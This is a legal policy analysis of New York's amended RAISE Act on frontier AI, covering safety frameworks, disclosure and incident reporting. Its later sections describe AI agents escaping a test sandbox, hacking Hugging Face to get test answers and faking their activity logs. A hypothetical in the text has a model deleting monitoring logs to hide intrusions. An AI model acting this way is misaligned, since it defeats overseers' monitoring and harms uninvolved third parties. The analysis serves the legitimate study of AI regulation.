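Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that nothing in California's version stops a company from writing that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. That claim is slightly too strong for New York, where the amended text defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" and requires details on a list of topics. The attorney general could therefore argue that an empty document is not a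 framework. But a document describing a real but lax process would meet the definition.

Under section 1428 of the amended text, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the new office's costs. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but does not address whether its models are safe. A company that has filed and paid could therefore release a dangerous model without breaking section 1428.

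### One failed test under both texts

A hypothetical company is large enough that both versions of the act cover it. Before it launches a frontier model, its testers try 100 ways of getting the model to give expert help with making a dangerous pathogen. The safeguards block 70 attempts and the other 30 succeed. A competitor is about to launch, so the company releases the model anyway.

Under the June text, the attorney general could sue over both the inadequate safeguards and the release. The company's written protocol would not settle the case, although a protocol that called 30 successful attempts unacceptable would be damaging evidence. The company could argue that a failed test does not prove an unreasonable risk, since an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, similarly argues that the real danger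 is access to the materials, not AI. A judge would have to weigh that argument against the test results and the cost of waiting for a fix. If the attorney general won, the court could fine the company and order it to withdraw the model.

Suppose the amended text applies and the company has a strict framework, which promises not to release a model until its safeguards block at least 99 of 100 attempts. The release breaks that promise, and the attorney general has to prove only the breach, which is much easier than proving that a risk was unreasonable. A public statement by the company that it had followed its framework would be a further violation unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million.

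The company could avoid this by changing the framework first. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It might lower its threshold to 60 blocked attempts on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the company must comply with the published framework until it publishes the change. The law does not settle this question, but the company can avoid it by publishing the new framework before releasing the model.

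**The amended text, with a permissive framework.** Suppose instead that the framework requires senior managers to review test results and weigh them against the model's benefits and the state of competition. The managers discuss the 30 successful attempts and approve the release. The company has followed its framework, so the release is lawful under the act. It must summarize the test results at release, so outsiders may learn that the safeguards failed, unless the company redacts the details for a permitted reason such as public safety. If an attack followed, victims could still sue under ordinary tort law, which neither version of the act displaces.

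Lapowsky reported that the redline's wording would not prevent a company from releasing a model that failed its tests. This is true of the permissive framework but not quite of the strict one, which at least exposes the company to a penalty. The difference gives companies a reason to promise less, because a cautious company that commits to a firm limit takes on a legal risk that a competitor with vaguer commitments avoids.

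### Arguments for deleting the ban

Critics called the ban's standard vague. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, written for the technology trade association NetChoice, Hedger (2025) called standards such as "unreasonable risk" "perilously ambiguous" for a technology with virtually infinite uses. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave no examples, metrics or probability thresholds and left the decision to the attorney general. Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, added in Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* that developers would have to assess risks at release, when those risks are still largely speculative.

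Bores replied that any law on a fast-moving technology has to trade detail for flexibility. Tech Oversight Project's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025) says that the bill asked only for "a basic duty of care as would apply in any other industry". That answers only part of the objection, because companies in other industries can look to decades of court cases and settled customs to work out what reasonable care requires. Frontier developers have few such precedents or customs, and the first to misjudge the standard could have faced a $10 million penalty.

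The Reason Foundation overstates the attorney general's power, since a court would have made the final decision. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society made a more modest claim, telling Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", as it does with many laws. The Legislature could also have made the ban less vague instead of deleting it. The amended text creates an office that can make rules, and lawmakers could have told it to define unreasonable risk or list sufficient safeguards.

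**Misuse by third parties.** Hedger compares the bill to holding a car manufacturer liable when a driver speeds. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, says the bill would hold developers responsible for uses they cannot control and would especially harm publicly shared models. Ebers would put more of the burden on the companies that modify and deploy models, because they can better assess the risks of a particular use.

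The June text's rule on intervening actors already answered much of this objection. Victims could not sue under the act, and a developer could argue in court that someone else was responsible. The comparison with cars is also incomplete, because a manufacturer is responsible for defective brakes, and the ban likewise concerned the model and its safeguards.

The objection is stronger for open-weight models. Labenz gave the example of Meta, which can train a model to refuse dangerous requests but cannot stop others from training the refusals away. Bores answered that the bill was neutral between open and closed models, and that anyone who thinks some capabilities should never be public has already accepted a limit. He did not expect the ban to change companies' behavior, but his answer implies that it could have blocked the release of some future open models even if their developers had taken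 every other precaution.

Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC, told City & State that a framework similar to California's would create a national standard (*Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*). The RAISE Act's sponsors instead wanted California's law to be a minimum that other states could build on.

The ban did not strictly conflict with California's SB 53, which does not require anyone to release a model, so a company could have obeyed both laws by holding a dangerous model back. The practical objection is that New York would have set the rule for the whole country, since few developers would launch a model everywhere except New York. That is a real drawback for other states, but the final deal accepted other differences from California's law, including a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

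Political feasibility may explain the deletion better than legal conflict does. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, finds that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

### Arguments for keeping it

The main argument against the deletion is that disclosure does not stop a dangerous release. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that under SB 53 a company can discover a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market and have no duty to reduce it. The group offers the RAISE Act's safety standards and its ban as the remedy. Bores made the same case by analogy with tobacco, arguing that a company should have to act once its own tests show that its product will kill people.

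Disclosure does put some pressure on companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which calls SB 53 a good first step, accepts that the law lets the public and independent experts criticize companies' practices and holds companies to their own commitments. But public pressure depends on companies testing their models seriously. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The amended text requires large developers to describe their assessments in detail, which should make superficial testing easier to spot, but it sets no minimum standard for the tests.

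In the interview, Labenz suggested requiring companies to publish a plan and doing less to police whether their decisions were reasonable, a compromise close to the one New York eventually adopted. Bores objected that without standards for the plan, a company could submit a single sentence. The amended text partly meets that objection by listing topics the plan must cover.

Bores also said he did not expect the ban to change companies' behavior, because no board would want its product to kill 100 people and, as far as he could tell, no model at the time was dangerous enough for the ban to apply. If he was right, deleting it made little difference. He later gave Transformer a better reason for a legal standard, which was to counter "the extremely strong incentive to take a shortcut" on safety. A ban matters most when a usually careful company comes under enough commercial pressure to make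 an exception.

Companies sometimes hold models back without a ban. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model. According to CSIS, the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Under the amended text, a company in a similar position could release its model widely, and New York could penalize it for doing so only if the release violated the company's own framework.

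## What developers must write, publish and keep

With the release ban gone, the amended RAISE Act mainly requires developers to produce documents, chiefly the frontier AI framework and a report with each new model. The June text required a published document too, but it also set a standard for the protections described in that document.

### The safety and security protocol

The June text, in the New York State Senate's print, calls its document a "safety and security protocol". A large developer needs one before it deploys a frontier model. The protocol must:

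- describe reasonable protections that, if they worked, would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm
- describe cybersecurity measures against theft or misuse of the model, including by sophisticated attackers
- describe in detail how the developer tests whether the model poses an unreasonable risk
- make senior staff responsible for compliance
- enable the developer to comply with the rest of the act.

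Developers must test whether the danger would grow if someone modified the model, ran it with more computing power, combined it with other software or used it to build another frontier model. For example, a model that cannot carry out a cyberattack alone might be able to when connected to hacking tools. The amended text does not list situations that a developer's tests must cover.

Because the protocol's definition included the word "reasonable", a plan with weak protections would not have met it, and the attorney general could have challenged the plan itself. The amended text has no such standard. New York modeled the framework on California's SB 53, which, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, requires developers only to disclose "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California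 on Frontier AI*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) describe the approach more favorably, as one in which companies choose their own methods and standards but must then follow them.

The original act's phrase "reasonable protections" can be criticized as vague, just as the release ban can. The amended text is clearer about what companies must cover because it lists ten subjects, but it doesn't set a standard for how well they must address them.

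Developers may also need the framework earlier than they would have needed the protocol. The amended text covers companies from the start of training, so a company with enough revenue needs a framework during its first large training run, possibly months before it has anything to deploy.

### The ten subjects

Section 1421 of the amended text, in the New York State Senate's print, lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. They fall into three groups. The examples here are invented.

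**Testing and release.** The framework must explain how the company sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what protections it applies based on its assessments. It must also explain how the company reviews those assessments and protections before release or extensive internal use, and how it uses outside parties to check both. For example, a company might set its hacking threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended test network without help. It might then commit to monitor users for attacks, have a safety committee decide whether to release the model, and have an outside firm run tests for two weeks.

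**Security, incidents and internal use.** A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff, for instance by requiring two people to approve any transfer. It must also describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Finally, it must address the risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company that lets a model write code for its internal systems might describe how reviewers check that code for hidden changes.

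The framework must describe how the company uses national and international standards and industry best practices, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. It must also state what prompts an update and how the company decides that it has changed a model enough to need a new public report. The company must also describe the internal governance that makes sure staff follow the framework, for example a compliance team that reports to the board.

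### "In detail" and "handles"

California requires a framework on the same ten subjects. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the framework must describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" them, while New York's must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. City & State New York reported that lawmakers won both wording changes in the December negotiations. The sponsors' press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists the requirement for detail among the protections that go beyond California's.

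In July 2025, California's SB 53 would similarly have required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The phrase was gone by September, after legislators had simplified the disclosure duties in response to opposition. New York's June text also used "in detail", but only for the testing procedure, although Transformer described the requirement as covering many aspects of the protocol. The amended text goes further than the June text by requiring detail on all ten subjects.

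Lawyers and analysts have treated the difference as minor. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' frameworks "identical". Gluck thinks "handles" may change nothing in practice, or may modestly signal that the state expects a description of real operations. The words "in detail" are probably the more important change, but Gluck's comparison chart leaves them out.

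These changes in wording matter because the attorney general can seek a penalty when a large frontier developer fails to publish a "compliant document", so a framework that is too vague could itself be a violation. Suppose a company writes only that it "works with external experts where appropriate". That describes an approach, but it is hard to call it a detailed account of how the company handles outside testing, because it omits who does the testing, when, and with what access. "Handles" also suggests present practice, so a set of principles or future plans would be a weak answer. Because New York copied most of the surrounding text word for word, a court might infer that the Legislature intended the words it changed to have a different meaning.

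The law does not define "in detail", and a company can describe a poor process at great length. The law also leaves unclear whether a company must do everything on the list. A company that never uses outside testers could argue that it handles the subject by deciding against them. The attorney general could reply that a company cannot describe in detail how it uses third parties if it uses none. The new state office could settle such questions by rule.

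Much will depend on whether state officials read the frameworks closely. Phillips-Robins and Singer question whether California and New York have the capacity and understanding to enforce their laws. New York has since taken one step toward enforcement. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, EconoTimes reported.

### Following the framework and changing it

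The June text required developers to "implement" their protocols. Under the amended text, developers must implement and "comply with" their frameworks, and they can be fined for breaching them.

An early dispute in California shows how a compliance case might go. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. Those safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

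OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests indicated its model could not. But it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

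An ambiguous commitment helps a company in a case like this, because the state has to prove that the company broke it. Arguing ambiguity would be riskier in New York, where a company that calls its framework unclear about when a safeguard applies comes close to admitting that it did not describe its safeguards in detail.

A company can also change a commitment it no longer wants to keep. Both versions of the act require a review every year. Under the June text, the review must consider changes in the models' abilities and in industry best practices, and the developer must publish any material changes and send them to the state. The amended text sets a 30-day deadline and requires a justification, neither of which is in the June text. Only material changes need a justification, although the sponsors' press release describes a duty to justify "any changes". The law does not define "material".

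The justification puts the company's reasons on record, which makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly, though the reasons do not have to persuade anyone. A company that halves its outside testing because a competitor did must say so or give another reason, and a false reason could break the rule against misleading statements.

### OpenAI's framework as an example

OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) introduced the document on 28 May 2026, about three months after the Codex dispute, and kept the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. This division may reduce the company's legal exposure, because SB 53 arguably no longer compels OpenAI to keep a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

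The new framework names the laws of California and the European Union but not New York's, which had not yet taken effect. The ten subjects in New York's law match California's, so the framework still gives a fair idea of what compliance with New York's law looks like.

OpenAI's framework is strongest on thresholds. It sets out three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and three for loss of control, each with examples. A model reaches the second weapons tier if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", but an outside expert could still use the descriptions to argue about whether a particular model has reached a tier. The framework is less specific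 about what happens once a model does. It does not assign particular safeguards to each tier, and it rules out deployment when the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels without stating what those levels are.

The passage on outside assessment is much less detailed. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and the framework lists some forms this could take, such as stress tests of safeguards when a model approaches a new tier. The framework does not commit the company to using outside evaluators for any model or specify how much access they would get.

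The framework covers internal use in even less detail. Its risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight, but it does not identify those cases. New York's text lists evading oversight as only one example of internal risk, so a framework should also address dangers such as an employee using an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack. The framework's thresholds would probably satisfy New York's wording, but its passages on outside experts and internal use would need more detail if the attorney general read "in detail" strictly.

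### The report with each new model

The amended text also requires a transparency report, which Cooley notes has no counterpart in the June text. Every frontier developer must publish one on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

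A company can put this information in a system card or model card, which leading developers already publish with a new model to describe its tests and limits. Those developers mostly need to check that the card covers everything on the list.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required fuller summaries, including the results of outside evaluations, how much access the evaluators had before release, whether they were independent and what limits the company had placed on them. A company that released a model despite a catastrophic risk would also have had to explain its decision. The final bill dropped these requirements, and New York copied the final bill. To cover outside evaluation, a developer may now need only one sentence stating that an outside firm ran a quarter of the tests.

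A developer doesn't need a transparency report for a model that only it uses, because the duty begins when it deploys the model to a third party. Gluck reads the report as also covering assessments of internal use. But the California committee lists removing those assessments from public disclosure as one of the changes that narrowed SB 53. Developers instead send summaries of them confidentially to the state.

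### What the state and the public can see

| Matter | June text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for protections | Reasonable, and able to reduce the risk appropriately | None |
| State's access | A redacted copy, and a nearly complete one on request | The published version, unless the new office requires more |
| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Not required; large developers publish summaries |
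| Responsible staff | Protocol designates senior personnel | Framework describes governance; no named officer |
| Redactions | No explanation required | Developer must describe and justify them where it safely can |
| Keeping documents | Full protocol, its revisions and test records, for as long as the model is deployed plus five years | Redacted material only, for five years |
| Outside assessment | No duty to describe it | In the framework and in large developers' reports |
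| Internal use | Counts as deployment, so a protocol must come first | A required subject of the framework |

Cooley adds a yearly independent audit and protection for whistleblowers to the list of losses. The June text contained neither.

The state's loss of access is probably the most serious change. Under the June text, the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for the protocol at any time and compare it with the public version. The developer could hold back only what federal law required it to. Under the amended text, the developer decides what it must remove to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and the state sees only the version the public sees. If officials suspect that a redaction hides a weakness, they will have to seek the missing text through an investigation or a lawsuit.

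The new office could restore some of this access, because the amended text lets it consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. The redaction clause covers documents that a developer "publishes", so the office could argue that its copy should be unredacted.

In return, a developer that removes a passage must tell the public what kind of information it took out and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. For example, it might say that a missing page describes a filter that attackers could study. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to prepare procedures for justifying redactions and for keeping the unredacted versions.

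The June text required developers to make test records only "as and when reasonably possible". It did not make the records public or give the state an express right to demand them. Their main use would have been as evidence. If a company reported that its safeguards had blocked 95 of 100 dangerous requests, an outside team with the records could have rerun the same requests and might have found that they were too easy to block. A published summary of the result does not allow that check.

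The June text and the amended text can require developers to keep records for periods that differ by years. Suppose a developer publishes a redacted document in March 2027 about a model that it withdraws in March 2033. Under the June text, it must keep the full protocol until March 2038, five years after withdrawal. The amended text also sets a five-year period but does not specify when it begins. If it begins at publication, the developer may destroy the redacted material in March 2032, while the model is still in use.

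### False and misleading statements

The June text barred large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents the act requires, so the attorney general would have had to prove what a developer knew.

The amended text drops that condition. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large frontier developer must not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The California committee counts this exemption among the changes that weakened SB 53 compared with earlier drafts. But the new rule is stricter about careless mistakes than New York's June text, because a false statement made in good faith must also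 have been reasonable to be exempt.

Suppose an executive of a large developer tells an interviewer that the company's new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. The executive believes this but has not read the test results, which show that the model can. The June text would probably not apply, because the executive did not know the statement was false and was not discussing a required document. The company could be liable under the amended text because making the claim without checking was unreasonable.

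The June text expressly covers omissions, such as a company knowingly leaving a serious weakness out of its safety document. The amended text mentions only statements, so the attorney general would have to show that the omission made something else in the document misleading, or that the document was not detailed enough to comply.

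## Reporting incidents within 72 hours

Both versions of the RAISE Act require developers to tell the state within 72 hours when something has gone wrong, but the amendments greatly shortened the list of events they must report.

### When the clock starts

Under the June text printed by the New York State Senate, a large developer must report a "safety incident" within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. Under the amended text, any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has.

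California's SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery to report an incident, according to the copy of the statute at Counsel Stack. City & State New York reported that Hochul's redline also allowed 15 days and required a report only when an incident had definitely taken place. In the December negotiations, legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" clause.

Without the clause, a developer could delay its report by leaving an internal investigation open, because a company decides for itself when it has "determined" something. A court would probably start the 72 hours at the earlier of the two starting points. A developer might argue that the word "or" lets it pick the later one, but that reading would make the clause pointless.

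City & State New York also wrote that the bill the Legislature passed in June required companies to report threats they believed to be imminent. But the bill has no such requirement and covers only incidents that have already occurred.

### The 24-hour rule

The amended text adds a shorter deadline, copied from SB 53. If a developer finds that a critical safety incident has put someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Depending on the incident, that might be the police or a public safety agency.

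The 24-hour duty applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and for most of those someone must already have been hurt. If thieves stole a model and used it to take over a hospital's equipment, the theft would not be a critical safety incident until a patient was injured, even if the danger was imminent. The duty would then apply if others were still in danger.

The 72-hour duty is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, but it is unclear from the text whether the 24-hour notice replaces the 72-hour report. Since the two may go to different agencies, it is safer for a developer to send both.

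### An example with dates

In this hypothetical case, a company's engineers use an unreleased frontier model to write software.

- **Monday 1 March 2027, 9 a.m.** An engineer finds that the model has been deleting entries from the logs the company uses to monitor it. Nobody was testing the model for deception.
- **Tuesday 2 March, 3 p.m.** The company learns that the deleted entries hid the model's attempts to break into an electricity grid's control systems.
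- **Wednesday 3 March, 11 a.m.** The company discovers that the model got in, and that a hospital could lose power at any moment.
- **Monday 8 March, 10 a.m.** The company's safety committee formally concludes that a critical safety incident has occurred.

The deleted entries point to deception, but the amended text makes deception reportable only if it also shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. By Tuesday afternoon the company has facts that support a reasonable belief in both, so its report is due by 3 p.m. on Friday 5 March. If the 72 hours ran only from the committee's decision, the company would have until Thursday 11 March. Because of Wednesday's discovery, the company must also warn a suitable authority by 11 a.m. on Thursday 4 March.

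Under SB 53, the ordinary report would be due on 17 March, 15 days after Tuesday's discovery. The company might argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the committee met, which would move the deadline to 23 March.

The report can be brief. Under both versions of the New York act, it must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The amended version also requires companies to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such brief reports are unlikely to explain how a company detected a problem, how long it took to respond or whether it had missed earlier warnings.

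A short form suits a three-day deadline because a company may not know much more by then. The weakness is that the law does not require a follow-up, although a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report. The new state office could fill this gap, since the amended text lets it consider requiring more information after an incident.

### What counts as an incident

Under the June text, a known case of critical harm is a safety incident. So are four kinds of event that need not have hurt anyone, if they provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

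- A model acts autonomously, other than at a user's request.
- Someone steals, leaks, misuses or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or the weights "escape".
- A technical or administrative control fails critically.
- Someone uses a model without authorization.

The amended text has four categories of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm:

- Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, results in death or bodily injury.
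- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

If thieves copied the weights of a model that can give expert help with biological weapons, the June text would probably require the developer to report the theft within 72 hours, because criminals would then have dangerous capabilities. The amended text would not require a report until the theft led to a death or an injury, and by then the state would have lost the chance to warn laboratories and suppliers.

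The new definition is wider in one respect, because a single injury, even a minor one, is enough for two of the categories. If a developer loses control of a model that operates machinery and the machinery breaks a worker's arm, the developer must report it. The June text would have required evidence that the accident pointed to a greater risk of mass casualties or damage on the scale of $1 billion. But the amended text does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that the accident was an ordinary malfunction.

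There is a reasonable case for a shorter list. AI agents often do things that their users did not ask for, and people often use software without permission. Under the June text, developers would have had to use the phrase "demonstrable evidence" to separate alarming cases from trivial ones, and each would have applied it differently. A cautious company might have sent the state many reports of minor incidents while a less cautious one sent nothing. It is usually easier to establish whether someone was injured.

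But a list built around injuries leaves out the warnings that are most useful to the state. Arnold and Llerena point out that governments would hear about mass casualties anyway. They propose that developers report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and that companies get more time in most cases, with a simple notice first if necessary and a fuller account later. New York's final deal instead sets a short deadline for a short list. The state would probably have learned more from the June text's list with a 15-day deadline than from California's list with a 72-hour one.

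### Deception that harms nobody

Several accounts describe the California wording as covering only harm that has already happened. Lapowsky reported that the redline would require disclosure "only after the harm has occurred". According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, lists only death, bodily injury and damage of more than $1 billion.

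All three leave out the deception category, which does not require any harm. In the March example, the company has to report by Friday even if the model never gets into the grid. For this one kind of event, the amended text stays close to the June text, under which evidence of increased risk is enough to require a report.

The category is still narrow. The model must deceive its developer, not a customer or another company, and the deception must be aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. The increase in risk must also be "material", a word the June definition does not use.

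### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find answers to the test. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) writes that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

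Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI at first treated the breach mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to "misaligned strategies", meaning strategies their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks.

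It is hard to tell when OpenAI first knew enough to trigger a 72-hour reporting deadline, because important facts are still missing. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI gave outside researchers access to only 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregular behavior as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

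New York's amended text was not yet in effect in July, but it defines a critical safety incident the same way as California's law, which was. Nobody was physically injured and the financial damage was small, so the three categories that require harm do not apply. Whether the incident was reportable therefore depends on the deception category, whose elements Arnold and Llerena examined one by one.

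In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was arguable whether the models had deceived OpenAI. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen information to complete its test, but they might just have been using every available means, and public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did. According to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR found in late August that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That finding makes deception much easier to argue, although a regulator would still want to know what the false entries concealed and whether they were meant to mislead OpenAI's monitoring.

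The incident probably occurred outside a test designed to elicit deception. SB 53's exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit such behavior, although KQED's article says it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena note that OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability in a controlled setting, and that as far as they knew, nobody had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.

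Arnold and Llerena consider the requirement that the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy. They argue that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the damage it could do, and that a breach with little financial harm is far from mass injury or $1 billion in losses. But the definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control as two ways such harm could arise, and the incident was a small example of both. The law does not specify a baseline for judging whether the risk has increased.

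California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" and that the companies' disclosures had been voluntary (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). OpenAI's witness declined to give a legal classification while the company was still investigating.

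Snow did not explain which element was missing. The legislator questioning him described the threshold in terms of casualties and damage, and neither mentioned deception. Snow also spoke before METR published its finding about the logs. A spokesperson for his office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". New York's office does not have to follow California's reading, and the evidence available since August would give it good grounds to ask for a report.

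The June text would probably have covered the incident. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the controls meant to contain them had failed, so the breach fits at least two of the June text's kinds of event. It also seems to be "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of critical harm, because the models had carried out a real attack on an uninvolved company without human direction. OpenAI could have argued otherwise, on the grounds that the intrusion had limited consequences and the models were running without their usual safeguards, but that argument looks weak. The June text did not require anyone to show that the models had been deceptive.

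New York's territorial limit complicates the answer under both texts. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) says that most of the agents were copies of an unreleased internal OpenAI research model. If OpenAI developed and ran that model entirely outside New York, the law would cover only the part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model that was also involved.

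Whether the amended definition covers a second group of incidents depends on whether the models tried to deceive their developer. Anthropic's representative told the California hearing that, after OpenAI's disclosure, the company reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations. An outside contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet, but the models had been told it was not connected. If the models believed they were still in an exercise, as the representative testified, they were not trying to deceive Anthropic, so the amended definition would not cover the intrusions. Under the June text, the failed isolation could have counted as a critical failure of controls.

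One of the models Anthropic reported was not a frontier model, so neither New York text would cover it. SB 53 does not require reports about less powerful foundation models either, but it has a sentence encouraging developers to send them, which New York did not copy.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

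### Who receives the reports

Under the June text, developers report directly to the attorney general, who can sue them, and to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, which prepares the state for emergencies. Under the amended text, they report to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must "consider" passing the reports to the attorney general "as appropriate". The attorney general may therefore see a report late or not at all.

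Unlike the June text, the amended text also gives the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the office. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

This channel could be useful when a victim notices an incident before the developer does. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. But an outsider would struggle to complete the form, which includes questions about why the event qualifies and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. A company in Hugging Face's position could describe the attack but might not know whose model was responsible or whether the model had deceived its developer.

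The office has discretion to share reports with "other governmental entities", taking into account matters such as the severity of the incident and any continuing danger. California's law instead names the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as recipients. New York's broader wording seems to allow sharing with other states, and Narayan proposes doing so securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's office "may" consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and security generally when it shares a report, whereas California's officials must "strongly consider" them.

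### Confidentiality

The amended text exempts incident reports from New York's Freedom of Information Law, under which people can request government records. The exemption also covers reports that the office shares with other agencies. The June text had no special exemption for incident reports, so the state could have withheld them only under the Freedom of Information Law's general exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

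Secrecy has some benefits. A developer may be more candid if competitors and attackers cannot read its report, and an early report may describe a weakness the developer has not yet fixed. But secrecy also prevents outside experts from checking the company's account. Arnold and Llerena credit outsiders with much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face breach, which was possible because both companies had published accounts of it. Neither version of the RAISE Act requires a developer to publish an incident report, and under the amended version the public can expect only anonymized totals in the office's annual report.

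The exemption also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers assessments of internal-use risk submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. The corresponding clause in SB 53 refers to California's transparency section, and New York seems to have kept the equivalent reference after moving the duty. Read literally, the exemption does not protect the summaries that developers send to the office. A court would probably correct the mistake, since section 1422 requires a confidential way to submit the summaries and restricts who may read them.

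### Quarterly summaries of internal-use risk

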